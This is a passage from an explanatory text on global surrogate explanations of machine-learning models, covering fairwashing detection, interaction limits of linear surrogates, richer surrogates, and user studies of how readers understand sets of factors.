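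An explanation can agree with a model on most decisions and still understate the gap between two groups. If the groups are equally large, changing only 3.6% of all decisions can reduce the gap by 7.2 points. The rule list disagreed with the forest on 9.2% of decisions, more than enough to produce a reduction of that size.

Weighted sums can hide unfairness too. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, used logistic regressions as explanations and required them to be at most half as unfair as the model. The explanations still agreed with more than 92% of the model's decisions on the census data, 96% on a bank's marketing data, 81% on the reoffending data and 90% on data about credit card defaults. The last figure is less striking because the models' gaps on those data were already at most 4 points. The manipulated explanations agreed about equally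 well with decisions on people not used in the fit, so testing on new cases would not expose them.

A global linear explanation allows a simple safeguard. The average estimate in a group equals the average output plus the average of estimate minus output. Subtracting one group from the other gives

gap in the estimates − gap in the outputs = difference between the groups' average errors

*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves this for explanations in general. Least squares makes the residuals uncorrelated with every column, so if the table has a yes/no column for the group, the average error is zero in both groups. This fit therefore reproduces the gap between the groups' average model outputs exactly on the cases used, even if its R² is low. This is another reason to include race and sex in the table, as Tan and colleagues did. The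 guarantee applies only to the average fitted output and no longer holds if someone converts the estimates into yes/no decisions.

An auditor who has the outputs and knows each person's group can compare the two groups' averages without needing an explanation of the model. Fairwashing therefore works best on people who see only the explanation. Even an auditor who can query the model has to trust that the company gives customers the same answers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proposes checking the answers against a second, trusted source of data, which doesn't have to match the audit interface perfectly.

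### Unequal faithfulness without manipulation

Later work tried to detect manipulated surrogates from the surrogates themselves. *Washing the Unwashable* (Shamsabadi et al., 2022) compares a surrogate's faithfulness across groups and reports significantly larger differences in fairwashed surrogates than in honest ones.

Explanations that aren't meant to mislead can also be less faithful for some groups. Balagopalan and colleagues measured this on data about income, law students' bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending, using two kinds of model and four explanation methods. Faithfulness differed between groups by up to 7%, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% below the average. A simulation also suggested that such gaps can make people's decisions less accurate for some groups than for others.

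*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) finds such disparities more often when the explained model is complex and non-linear. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, trace them partly to problems in the data, such as small samples and omitted variables. According to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), some divergence is inevitable with any imperfect surrogate, and detection cannot eliminate fairwashing in general. A large difference between groups is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that anyone manipulated the explanation.

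Balagopalan and colleagues also tried giving the groups more equal weight when fitting the explanation. This reduced the differences but did not remove them. In the earlier example with the shifted tenth, weighting both groups equally moves the intercept from −0.1 to −0.5. The error is then 0.5 for everyone, but the average error has risen from 0.18 to 0.5 because the sum still has no term for the shift.

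### Behaviour and internal computation

An explanation that passes all these checks reproduces the model's outputs on inputs like those tested, but it may still give little information about how the model computes them. One model might multiply each of two attributes by 2 and add the results, while another looks up the same totals in a stored table. Because their outputs are identical, a linear regression gives the same factors for both, with an R² of 1. Aïvodji and colleagues also cite work showing that a surrogate can closely match a model while using innocuous-looking features very different from the model's.

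Researchers use "faithfulness" both for reproducing a model's outputs and for representing its internal computation, which hides the difference. Kumar and Ahuja describe a faithful explanation as one that represents the model's internal computation, but their formal definition only requires a surrogate to reproduce the outputs for every input. Their explanations use quantities from inside the network, so they are closer to the computation than a regression on inputs is. But access to the network's internals may add little when the goal is to describe behaviour. When Liu and Yang gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two neural networks, its surrogates had a mean R² of 0.951, compared with 0.947 from queries alone.

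A homeowner who wants to know how a model prices houses only needs an explanation of its behaviour. A developer who needs to predict what the model will do in unfamiliar conditions has more reason to care about its mechanism, because two models that agree on every tested input can differ on others. Claims about mechanism need evidence from inside the model, such as whether changing an internal quantity changes the output as predicted.

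Looking sensible is also not good evidence that an explanation is faithful in either sense. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a plausible explanation may be unfaithful and a faithful one implausible, and that people who see an unexpected explanation can't tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault. One of the flaws in the stroke study reversed the effect of age on the predicted risk of death. A doctor who saw a negative factor for age might reasonably blame the regression. Querying the model about the same patients with their ages increased would show whether its predicted risk falls.

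## What one set of factors cannot express

A weighted sum can't reproduce curves, thresholds or interactions. A model's output follows a curve if, for example, an extra 500 square feet adds more to the price of a large house than to that of a small one. It has a threshold if, say, a risk score jumps at age 80. It has an interaction if the effect of one attribute depends on the value of another, as when a lift adds a lot to the price of a sixth-floor flat but nothing to that of a ground-floor flat.

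Querying the model on more cases brings the fitted sum closer to the best possible sum, but that sum stays equally far from the model. Suppose a model returns 0 for inputs below 0.5 and 1 for inputs above it. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line rises from −0.25 to 1.25 and has an R² of 0.75. A hundred queries give roughly this line and a million give it almost exactly, but no line fits these inputs with an R² above 0.75.

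Restricting the explanation to a small neighbourhood helps only if the model is nearly linear there. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) fitted surrogates to increasingly complex models near single cases and measured each surrogate's R². On all five datasets, R² fell fastest for linear surrogates.

### Two interactions worked through

Suppose a model uses two yes/no attributes, coded 1 and 0, and the four combinations are equally common. A lender's model might return 1 only if both are present, such as a job and a clean credit record. A fraud model might return 1 if exactly one is present, for instance if either the billing address or the delivery address is abroad but not both. Least squares gives these estimates:

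| First attribute | Second attribute | "Both present": output | Estimate | "Exactly one present": output | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| yes | no | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| no | yes | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| yes | yes | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |

Because the attributes are independent, each factor is the average output with the attribute minus the average output without it. For "both present", that is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 for each attribute. The average output is 0.25, so the intercept is 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25. The estimates have a variance of 0.125 and the outputs a variance of 0.1875, which gives an R² of 2/3. The explanation gets the direction of both effects right, but it outputs −0.25 for applicants with neither attribute, while the model outputs 0.

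For "exactly one present", the average output is 0.5 whether or not either given attribute is present. Both factors are therefore 0, and so is R². A reader would conclude that neither attribute matters, although together they fully determine the output. The test described earlier, which changes one attribute at a time, would reveal the mistake, because every change moves the output by 1, up in half the cases and down in the other half.

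If no order had both addresses abroad, though, a sum with two factors of 1 and no intercept would fit the fraud model perfectly. It would then estimate 2 for the first order with both addresses abroad.

Real data can contain a pattern close to "exactly one present". In *Surrogate Locally-Interpretable Models with Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained boosted trees to predict hourly bicycle rentals. Whether the day was a working day was among the three most important attributes, yet it hardly changed the prediction on average. Rentals peak during the morning and evening commutes on working days, while most rentals on other days are between 10 am and 4 pm. These differences largely cancel out over the day, so a single factor for working days would be close to zero.

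Opposite effects in different groups of people can cancel out in the same way. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes "phantom populations", where a single fit to several equally large groups describes an average case that doesn't exist. For example, if a model's risk score rises with body weight for half of the patients and falls equally fast for the rest, the factor for weight is zero. The paper distinguishes this from Simpson's paradox, in which a trend across all cases reverses within each group. If the slope is the same in every group, a weighted sum can handle Simpson's paradox with a yes/no column for the group, which lets the groups start from different levels. Opposite slopes also require a column that multiplies group by body weight.

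### More columns, more to read

Least squares only requires the estimate to be a weighted sum of columns, and the columns can contain anything computed from the attributes. A column with the square of living area can represent a curve, a yes/no column for "over 80" a threshold, and the product of two columns an interaction. With a product column, the fraud model is exactly

x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

The factors are now harder to read, because the 1 in front of x₁ is the effect of a foreign billing address only when the delivery address is domestic. When the delivery address is abroad, the effect is 1 − 2 = −1.

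Most richer surrogates add such columns systematically, which gives the reader more to take in. A plain explanation with four attributes has four factors and an intercept. Including all the pairwise products adds six more factors, or 231 more with 22 attributes. Cutting each of four attributes into five bands gives 16 factors. Fitting a separate sum to each of three groups of cases gives 15 numbers, plus the rules that define the groups. The surrogates in the stroke study by Liu and Yang, with 42 and a median of 128 terms, have far more than most people would read line by line.

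### Curves and pairs of attributes

In their audits, Tan and colleagues used a richer surrogate, an additive model with a curve for each attribute. The usual way to fit one is to give each attribute several columns that together form a spline, a curve made of short pieces joined end to end, and regress the model's outputs on all the columns. The reader sees one graph per attribute. The curves capture nonlinear effects and can approximate thresholds, but they don't help with interactions. For a yes/no attribute, a curve has only two points, so it contains no more information than a factor.

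Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, prove how much an additive description must leave out when the attributes are independent. Their proof uses partial dependence curves. The height of such a curve at two bathrooms, for example, is the model's average output when every house in the data is set to two bathrooms and its other attributes are left unchanged. The best additive description of the model is the average output plus the sum of these curves, each with its own average subtracted. The remainder averages zero whenever any single attribute is held fixed, so it is uncorrelated with every curve of one attribute. It accounts for the missing third of the variance in the "both present" example and all of the variance in the "exactly one present" example.

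Selbæk and Hammer also measured how well additive descriptions reproduce models trained on 13 real datasets. They trained four kinds of model on each dataset, including random forests and neural networks. The summed partial dependence curves had an average R² of 0.70 against the models' outputs. Curves built from SHAP, a widely used method that divides each output into contributions from the attributes, averaged 0.80. Rescaling each curve by least squares raised the averages to 0.81 and 0.82, respectively.

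Interactions may not account for all of the remaining fifth. These curves came from existing explanation methods, and curves fitted directly to the outputs might have done better. Eight of the datasets also involved predicted probabilities, and a model that is additive in log-odds has interactions on the probability scale. Correlated attributes also cause problems when someone reads partial dependence curves off a graph and adds them up. In a simulation where all attributes correlated at 0.85, the summed curves reached an R² of only 0.54 against a neural network's outputs, and rescaling raised this to about 0.81.

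Adding a term for each important pair of attributes captures their interactions. Each term is usually a surface or a grid of values that the reader has to study separately. *SAILS* (2026) tries to make these terms easier to read by showing what form each interaction takes. It measures how the model's output changes as one attribute moves through a short interval, then fits an additive model to these changes. If the changes depend on another attribute, the two attributes interact. In the fraud example, moving the billing address abroad raises the output by 1 for domestic deliveries and lowers it by 1 for foreign ones. *SAILS* sorts interactions into three types and draws a different kind of graph for each. It works less well when attributes are strongly correlated or when three or more of them interact.

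### Bands of values

Insurers often prefer tables to curves. Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté (2020), in *When stakes are high*, developed a method called maidrr that turns a complex model into such a table:

1. Compute the model's partial dependence curve for each attribute.
2. Group values at which the curve has about the same height, with a penalty on the number of groups. An attribute whose values all end up in one group drops out.
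3. Do the same for pairs of attributes that interact strongly in the model.
4. Fit a regression with a yes/no column for every group except the reference.

The regression in step 4 uses the true outcomes, so the factors are label-fitted, even though the groups come from the model. Henckaerts and colleagues tested maidrr on six car insurance portfolios, with boosted trees predicting the number of claims. On average, maidrr's R² against the trees' outputs was 0.90, compared with 0.75 for a linear model and 0.78 for a small decision tree, both fitted directly to those outputs. A suitable form evidently mattered more here than the right target. But maidrr's advantage varied widely. On one portfolio the linear model scored 0.30 and maidrr 0.78, while on another the linear model was slightly ahead, at 0.89 against 0.86.

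For one of the portfolios, Henckaerts and colleagues print the whole equation. It has four attributes, with 11 factors and an intercept, and its R² against the model is 0.99. The sum is the logarithm of the expected number of claims, so each factor multiplies that number. An older man in an average region with no limit on his annual mileage has a predicted 0.09 claims a year. The prediction is 1.72 times as high for a woman, and 0.47 times as high for someone limited to 8,000 km. A reader can check these numbers one by one, which would be much harder with a set of curves. But estimates can jump between bands, so two drivers a year apart in age may get different estimates even if the model's predictions for them are almost the same.

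### A separate sum for each group

A decision tree can divide the cases into groups, or leaves, each with its own sum. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) prefers trees as surrogates for random forests because the two have a similar structure, and uses a linear regression as a comparison. An ordinary tree gives every case in a leaf the same estimate, so it often needs many leaves to approximate even a straight slope, far more than a tree with a sum in each leaf.

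SLIM, the method of Hu and colleagues, first fits an additive model to all of the original model's outputs. It then tries splitting the cases in two at various values of each attribute, fits a separate additive model to each part, and keeps the split that reduces the squared error most. It repeats this within each part until the improvement becomes too small. The curves in the additive models already capture non-linear effects, so the splits mainly capture interactions.

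Hu and colleagues explained boosted trees in every test. The last two columns below compare predictions with the labels, using AUC for the mortgages and R² for the rest. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen loan that defaulted than to a randomly chosen loan that didn't. All figures are for cases not used in the fit.

| Data | Leaves | Surrogate's R² against the model's outputs | Surrogate's accuracy | Model's accuracy |
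|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no interactions | 1 | 0.998 | 0.957 | 0.955 |
| Simulated, with interactions | 32 | 0.992 | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| The same, after pruning | 12 | 0.985 | 0.960 | 0.967 |
| Bicycle rentals | 3 | 0.986 | 0.914 | 0.928 |
| Mortgage defaults | several | 0.967 | 0.805 | 0.805 |

The three leaves for bicycle rentals are days off, working days below about 16°C and warmer working days. The curve for the hour accounted for more than 98% of the change in the curves at the first division, so the commuting pattern emerged without anyone having to suspect it. The reader still has up to 28 curves to look at. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that estimates can also jump at the edge of a leaf, so a working day at 15.9°C may get a noticeably different estimate from one at 16.1°C.

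GLEAMS, the method by Visani and colleagues that queries a model at evenly spread points, fits a weighted sum in each leaf. It keeps dividing each leaf until the sum has an R² above 0.95 or the leaf contains too few points. On two artificial functions made of linear pieces, the average R² was 1 and 0.98. For real data, Visani and colleagues reported the rank correlation between the size of each attribute's factor and the effect of varying that attribute. Within the leaves, this was 0.77 for a neural network trained on wine data but −0.19 for one trained on house sales, so the factors for houses ranked the attributes slightly worse than chance. They attribute the poor result to the larger number of attributes and expect more queries to help.

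*ExplainReduce* (2025) instead starts from many local explanations and selects a small set of them to serve as a global explanation. Besides faithfulness, it measures instability by applying each case's local model to the five most similar cases and measuring the errors. The same test would make sense for a tree with a sum in each leaf, because it exposes large jumps between neighbouring cases.

### Why not use the explanation instead of the model?

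Some of these surrogates are so faithful that the original model may seem unnecessary. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, so "one would not need the original model in the first place", and that any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and Rudin argues that people who can't tell when it is wrong can trust neither the explanation nor the model. She wants high-stakes decisions to rest on models that people can understand without a separate explanation.

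Rudin argues that when the data consist of meaningful attributes, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones, so following this advice need not reduce accuracy much. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results led to larger gains, because it exposed errors in the data. She also reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. Vidal and Ferry note more generally that many different models often predict almost equally well, so one can choose among them for other qualities, such as simplicity.

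The surrogate experiments mostly support her. SLIM's surrogate predicted mortgage defaults as well as the boosted trees did. The table that Henckaerts and colleagues intend as a replacement for the model increased prediction error by only 0.64% on average, compared with 4.8% for the linear surrogate. On Selbæk and Hammer's classification datasets, the four complex models had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model fitted to the labels and 0.883 for a linear model. Replacing a complex model with a plain weighted sum therefore usually loses some accuracy, and allowing curves roughly halves the loss. Eshbaugh's results showed that faithfulness alone doesn't justify a replacement.

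The other half of the dilemma is too strong as stated. Anyone who has the model's output for a case can subtract the explanation's estimate to see whether it is wrong and by how much, as users of the house-price table can. But a matching estimate doesn't show that the contributions behind it are right. Rudin gives the example of a surrogate based on race that imitates a model using only age and criminal history.

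Rudin's advice also doesn't help people who can't choose the model. A defendant can't replace COMPAS, and neither can a journalist or an outside auditor. Rudin notes that companies profit from keeping such models secret, and sees policy as the only way around this. Outsiders can often get only an imperfect explanation, but it can be quick to produce. In Liu and Yang's study, the language model took a median of 16 minutes to audit a model through queries alone. This argument is much weaker when the company that owns the model makes it. Replacing a model already in use may take time and need a regulator's approval, which is a reason to explain it in the meantime but not to keep it indefinitely.

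Another reply is that an approximate description can be good enough for a stated purpose. The manager of a bicycle scheme may reasonably keep the boosted trees for their slightly better forecasts and use the three-leaf surrogate to plan staffing, because a wrong explanation for one hour does little harm. A regulator who wants to know whether predicted claims generally rise with a car's power can also work with an average. Rudin accepts that such descriptions can be useful, but would call them "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. The reply fails when the purpose is to justify a decision about one person. A prisoner refused parole needs to know what counted against him, and if the model's decision depended on an interaction between factors, a weighted sum may give him the wrong reason.

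## One set of factors or several: what readers understand and remember

Splitting the cases into groups makes an explanation more faithful but gives people more to read. Bo and colleagues tested whether readers benefit on balance. They explained the random forest's house price predictions in four ways, ranging from one set of factors for all houses to a separate set for each house, and measured how well people could then predict the forest's prices.

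### Four explanations of the same forest

Bo and colleagues fitted four explanations to the forest's outputs, each with the same four attributes. The simplest is the global linear explanation, which has four factors and an adjustment that apply to every house.

A "Subglobal" explanation has two sets of factors, one on each side of a cut in a single attribute. A program finds the cut with the same kind of search as SLIM in the previous section, but fits a weighted sum on each side instead of curves. For the houses, the best cut was at a living area of 2,500 square feet. According to Wang and colleagues, who later extended the study, a bathroom adds $16k below the cut and $57k above it, while a thousand square feet add $63k below and $240k above.

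An "Incremental" explanation uses the same cut but describes the large houses by how they differ from the small ones. The larger group of cases gets base factors wᵣ, and the smaller group gets wᵣ + Δwᵣ, where Δwᵣ is the increment for attribute r. The fit chooses both together by minimising

Σᵢ (ỹᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ × Σᵣ |Δwᵣ|

This is the lasso penalty again, applied only to the increments so that the reader has fewer numbers to learn. Setting λ to zero gives the two separate sets written differently, while a very large λ removes all the increments and leaves a single set.

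| Attribute | Separate set for small houses | Base factor | Increment for large houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bathroom | $16k | $25k | 0 |
| A thousand square feet | $63k | $95k | +$120k |
| One step of grade | $120k | $140k | 0 |
| One year of age | $2.4k | $3.1k | +$0.76k |
| Adjustment | −$697k | −$917k | −$371k |

For a house of 2,800 square feet, the reader adds $95k and $120k to get $215k per thousand square feet, so the living area contributes about $600k. In one of the study's examples, a 16-year-old house of this size with 2.5 bathrooms gets an estimate of $667k, and the forest predicts $645k.

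The base factors differ from the separate set for small houses because they also apply to large houses, which makes them less faithful. For the 66-year-old house from the first section, which the forest prices at $336k, the separate set gives $314k and the base factors give $296k.

Bo and colleagues also moved the cut by hand, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of living area. The program's cut gave the lowest error, and the increments for bathrooms and grade stayed near zero wherever they put the cut. The increment for living area also disappeared when the cut was below 1,800 square feet.

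The fourth kind of explanation is local, and LIME produces a new set of factors for each house. A reader must learn five numbers with a single set, eight with the base factors and increments, and ten with two separate sets. Local explanations have five numbers per house, and they don't combine into a general rule, however many the reader sees.

### How close each explanation comes to the model

The table shows the mean absolute error against the models' outputs in cross-validation, which scores each case with a fit made without that case. The errors for heart disease are in percentage points of risk. The best cut was at age 58 for heart disease and at 92 horsepower for fuel consumption.

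| Cases | Single set | Two separate sets | Base and increments | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All houses | $68.4k | $48.5k | $53.8k | $32.4k |
| Small houses | $54.3k | $35.1k | $41.3k | $26.9k |
| Large houses | $107.0k | $85.1k | $87.7k | $47.0k |
| Heart disease | 18.2 points | 15.5 points | 15.7 points | 8.9 points |
| Fuel consumption | 1.91 mpg | 1.08 mpg | 1.11 mpg | 0.53 mpg |

A second set of factors reduces the error by 29% for houses, 15% for heart disease and 43% for cars. Writing the second set as increments loses about a quarter of that gain for houses and very little for heart disease and cars. The second set also helps with small houses, because a single set is a compromise between the two groups.

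Bo and colleagues then trained the first three forms on the labels to test how well they could replace the forest. For heart disease, they used a logistic version.

| Data and measure | Random forest | Single set | Two separate sets | Base and increments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houses, mean error | $132.5k | $145.1k | $138.1k | $139.8k |
| Heart disease, correct predictions | 85.4% | 69.9% | 71.5% | 70.6% |
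| Fuel consumption, mean error | 2.65 mpg | 3.25 mpg | 2.78 mpg | 2.84 mpg |

For houses, two separate sets trained on sale prices have an error only 4% larger than the forest's, which supports Rudin's view that a readable model is often nearly as accurate. The heart disease results don't support it, because all three forms lose about 15 percentage points. In the smaller of the two patient groups, the single set was right 56% of the time.

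### What readers could predict

Testing whether people understand a model requires deciding what they should be able to do with it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) treat interpretability as something that nobody can observe directly. A designer can change the number of attributes or whether the model's workings are visible, and measure the effects on people. The researchers measured whether people could predict the model's output, how far people's own predictions deviated from the model's, and whether they noticed its errors. Bo and colleagues adapted the study's table of factors but tested only whether people could predict the model.

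They began by asking 14 students to think aloud while using the explanations. Most found a single set unrealistic because they expected a bathroom or a square foot to be worth different amounts in different houses. But their expectations weren't always right about the forest. One student thought extra living area should matter less in a large house, while the fitted factor rises from $63k to $240k. Another believed the increments would give more accurate values, but they are slightly less faithful than two separate sets.

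In the main experiment, 160 people passed the screening questions and 336 failed. Each participant saw one kind of explanation and worked through 30 houses, drawn from a pool in which half were large. For each house, there were three steps:

1. With the factors hidden, the participant estimated the explanation's total and the forest's price.
2. The factors and the total appeared, and the participant estimated the forest's price again.
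3. The participant saw the forest's actual price.

In the first step, participants earned a small bonus for estimates within 10% of the forest's price. The average house price was $590k. Some figures in the table are the same because Bo and colleagues report averages over groups that performed similarly.

| Measure | Single set | Two separate sets | Base and increments | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
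| Time per house, factors hidden | 46.8 s | 55.7 s | 46.8 s | 55.7 s |
| Error about the explanation's total, factors hidden | $231.6k | $134.2k | $134.2k | $231.6k |
| Error about the forest's price, factors hidden | $270.1k | $172.6k | $172.6k | $172.6k |
| Error about the forest's price, factors in view | $145.1k | $66.0k | $66.0k | $66.0k |

Readers of the single set were among the fastest but made the largest errors in estimating the forest's predicted price, whether or not they could see the explanation. (The $145.1k is unrelated to the identical figure in the previous table.) Even in the better groups, people working from memory were off by 29% of the average price.

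Lower faithfulness may not be the only reason the single set did worse. A participant who copied the displayed total would have made the same error as the explanation. With equal numbers of small and large houses, the faithfulness figures imply an error of about $81k for the single set and $54k on average for the other three. Readers' errors were only a little larger than this for the other three, but much larger for the single set. Perhaps the houses in the experiment were unusually hard for the single set. Or perhaps readers who had seen it miss by a lot began to trust their own guesses instead, in which case an unfaithful explanation harms readers' estimates more than you would expect from its average error.

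Another surprise is that readers of the single set were poor at estimating the explanation's own total, though they had the fewest numbers to learn. Bo and colleagues had expected them to do best. They may have done poorly because the third step taught people the forest's prices, which are a worse guide to the total when the explanation is less faithful.

Large houses were harder for everyone. Bo and colleagues report that two sets of factors helped most with these, but their figures for this comparison are inconsistent, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

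The experiment can't show that a single set is better than no explanation, because every group had an explanation and everyone saw the forest's actual price after each house. The screening questions also tested the format that each participant would use. If more people failed the questions about two sets, the participants who remained in those groups may have been better with numbers. Bo and colleagues report only the total number of failures. Screening alone probably doesn't explain a difference as large as $66.0k against $145.1k, but it could explain part of it.

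### What readers remembered

After the 30 houses, participants typed in the factors they remembered for houses in general, for small houses and for large ones. The four groups did about equally well on most factors. But on the adjustment, readers of the base factors and increments were closer by $456k on average than readers of the single set or of local explanations. This is a big difference, even for adjustments that ranged from −$697k for small houses to −$1,660k for large ones.

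The difference isn't purely one of memory, however. Readers of the single set had never seen separate adjustments for small and large houses, and readers of local explanations had seen different adjustments for every house, so both groups had to guess some of the answers. Comparing increments with two separate sets is a fairer test of whether increments are easier to remember, and that difference was not statistically significant. Increments have a clearer advantage in speed, since their readers took about nine seconds less per house.

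Participants didn't notice these differences. They rated all four explanations as somewhat helpful (0.84 on average, on a scale from −3 to 3), and they found it somewhat difficult to predict without the explanation, whichever one they had seen. A company that chose an explanation based on users' helpfulness ratings could therefore have chosen the least accurate one.

Earlier research found that an explanation can be easy to remember but hard to use. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) compared three displays of models that predict Boston house prices from up to 12 attributes. One display had a bar for each linear factor, another had a curve for each attribute, and the third mixed bars with a few simplified curves. The models predicted recorded prices rather than a black box's outputs, but people still had to read factors in the same way.

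Abdul and colleagues first measured how long people took to study displays of different complexity. A bar added about two thirds as much to the logarithm of reading time as a straight-line graph, although both give the same information about an attribute. In the main experiment, 398 of 1,858 people passed a test on reading charts. Each studied one display, then reproduced parts of it from memory by drawing the curves and setting the bars. People read the bars and the mixed display faster than the full set of curves, and reproduced them more accurately. One participant said that some curves looked no different from random noise.

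The order reversed when people had to apply what they had seen. With the display back in view, they answered questions such as how much the price would change if an attribute rose from one value to another. Readers of the bars made the largest errors, and readers of the full set of curves made the smallest. The researchers scored the answers against the model on display, so a poor fit can't explain this result. Readers of a curve can compare its height at two points, while readers of a bar have to multiply its factor by the change in the attribute. Several participants struggled with the arithmetic or with negative factors. The house-price table avoids much of this difficulty by printing each product next to its factor.

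Both studies excluded most of the people who tried to take part. About 32% passed the screening in the house-price experiment and 21% in the one with bars and curves. The results therefore describe people who are comfortable with numbers and charts. Other people may find even a single set of four factors too much.

### Relating one set of factors to another

People sometimes need two sets of factors because they use two models. A doctor might see one model's risk score for diabetes and another's for heart disease. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people apply what they learned from one explanation to other decisions, where it may be wrong. Their "Transferable XAI" shows how the factors for the second task differ from those for the first. Bo and colleagues' increments are the special case in which one task covers small houses and the other covers large houses.

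For two prediction tasks with the same attributes, Wang and colleagues multiply each factor by a scale κ:

factor for the second task = κ × factor for the first task

The method fits both sets of factors together, minimising the sum of the squared errors for the two tasks and a penalty λ × Σᵣ |κᵣ − 1|. The penalty pushes each scale κᵣ towards 1, so that many factors stay the same and the reader only has to learn the ones that change. In one example, the first task is to explain a neural network's diabetes risk score, and the second is to explain its heart disease score.

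| Attribute | Factor for diabetes | Change shown to the reader | Factor for heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (years) | 0.5 | 1.6 times bigger | 0.8 |
| High blood pressure | 5.8 | similar | 5.8 |
| Chest pain | 8.6 | 1.8 times bigger | 15 |
| Body mass index | 0.5 | similar | 0.5 |
| Average blood sugar (%) | 15 | 5.1 times smaller, opposite | −3 |
| Relative with diabetes | 7.9 | 1.1 times smaller | 7 |

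The wording "5.1 times smaller" is deliberate, because a scale of 0.2 looks closer to 1 than a scale of 5 does, although both change a factor by the same ratio.

The two explanations may also use different attributes for the same task. A doctor may prefer body mass index, while a patient thinks in terms of weight and height. Let x₁ be the column of the doctor's attributes and x₂ the column of the patient's, each measured from its average. If x₁ is approximately Mx₂ for some table of numbers M, then substituting Mx₂ for x₁ in the doctor's weighted sum gives

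w₂ = Mᵀw₁

where w₁ and w₂ are the doctor's and the patient's factors. In Wang and colleagues' example, body mass index is approximately 0.3 × weight − 0.2 × height and has a factor of 0.5. Weight therefore receives 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. High blood pressure, which is also missing from the patient's list, has a factor of 5.4 and rises by 0.01 per kilogram, which adds another 0.05 and brings the factor for weight to 0.2. This is the same arithmetic by which an attribute picks up the effect of a missing one. Here the reader can see where the effect came from.

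Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of transfer on health risks, using US health survey data, and on air pollution in Beijing, where the two tasks were to predict fine and coarse particles. In the first experiment, all 400 participants saw factors for one task. For the other task, they saw no explanation, the first task's factors, the second task's own factors, or the first task's factors with the scales. Each participant worked through 20 cases. The main measure was how closely people predicted the explanation's estimate. This measures whether they understood the explanation, but someone who predicts an unfaithful explanation perfectly may still be wrong about the model.

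People who saw the scales predicted the explanation's estimates best, for both health and air pollution. They were also better at judging how much each factor changed between the tasks. But they didn't remember the second task's factors any better than people who had seen those factors as a separate set.

The second experiment, with 222 participants, changed the attributes instead of the task, and its results were weaker. With the new attributes, people who saw the table M were no better at predicting the explanation's estimates or remembering the new factors than people who saw a separate set of factors. They were better at saying which attributes were related, but for health risks the overall difference between the groups on this question was not significant (p = 0.0148, against a threshold of 0.0114 after correction for multiple tests).

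In interviews beforehand, six of the eleven students who tried the table M found it clear, while students of nursing and public administration did not understand it. Some preferred separate sets because they were simpler. Wang and colleagues also warn that paying participants for correct answers encouraged them to think harder than they might in ordinary use. Showing how factors change between tasks therefore looks useful for people who regularly compare two models. Mapping one set of attributes onto another seems worthwhile only if people who use different attributes have to discuss the same prediction.

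### When a second set is worth its cost

A single set is the right choice if the model is close to linear for the cases that matter. Bo and colleagues avoided the New York apartment data that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had used because a single linear model already predicted those prices very accurately. With such data, a second set would give people more to learn but barely improve faithfulness. In simulations by Abdul and colleagues using house sales from Ames, Iowa, a linear model was slightly more accurate than one with curves.

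A single set of factors is also enough to answer questions about averages, such as whether a model's predicted prices generally rise with living area. The evidence against using a single set comes from people trying to predict the price of one house at a time.

For that purpose, a second set is worth having if it reduces the error on new cases enough to matter to users and the rule that separates the groups is easy to remember. Both conditions hold for the houses, where the living area factor nearly quadruples at a round number. The case is weaker for heart disease. Two sets lower the average error from 18.2 to 15.5 percentage points, which is still too large for a patient who wants to know whether the model puts the risk at 10% or 25%. A local explanation or the model's output would be more useful to that patient.

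Two sets also have a drawback that the experiments didn't measure: estimates can jump at the cut. At 2,500 square feet, the increments in the house example add $300k (2.5 × $120k) for living area and $0.76k for each year of age, but subtract $371k through the adjustment. The estimate for a one-year-old house therefore falls by about $70k when its living area rises from just under 2,500 square feet to 2,500. The drop shrinks with age and disappears at about 93 years. A reader who compared two nearly identical new houses could wrongly conclude that the forest lowers its estimates for extra space, when the drop comes from how the explanation divides the houses. Anyone who publishes two sets should check such pairs against the model and warn readers not to compare estimates across the cut.

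If the same people deal with both groups, base factors with increments are usually better, because they are quicker to use and only about $5k less faithful for houses. Someone who deals with only one group doesn't need both sets. For example, an estate agent who sells only large houses can learn just the five numbers fitted to large houses, without having to remember the cut.

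## Estimating what drives a language model's decisions

A random forest receives a house as a row of numbers, but a language model receives a job application as text. The text has no column for experience or reputation, so there is nothing to regress on until someone decides what to count. Researchers usually solve this by writing the cases themselves:

1. List a few attributes and the values that each can take, such as one, five or nine years of experience.
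2. Draw a value for each attribute at random and put the values into a template that reads like an application.
3. Send each text to the model in a fresh conversation and record its score or choice.
4. Regress these outputs on the attribute values.

This is policy capturing again, with a judge that can rate 100,000 cases in a row.

### Why the values are random

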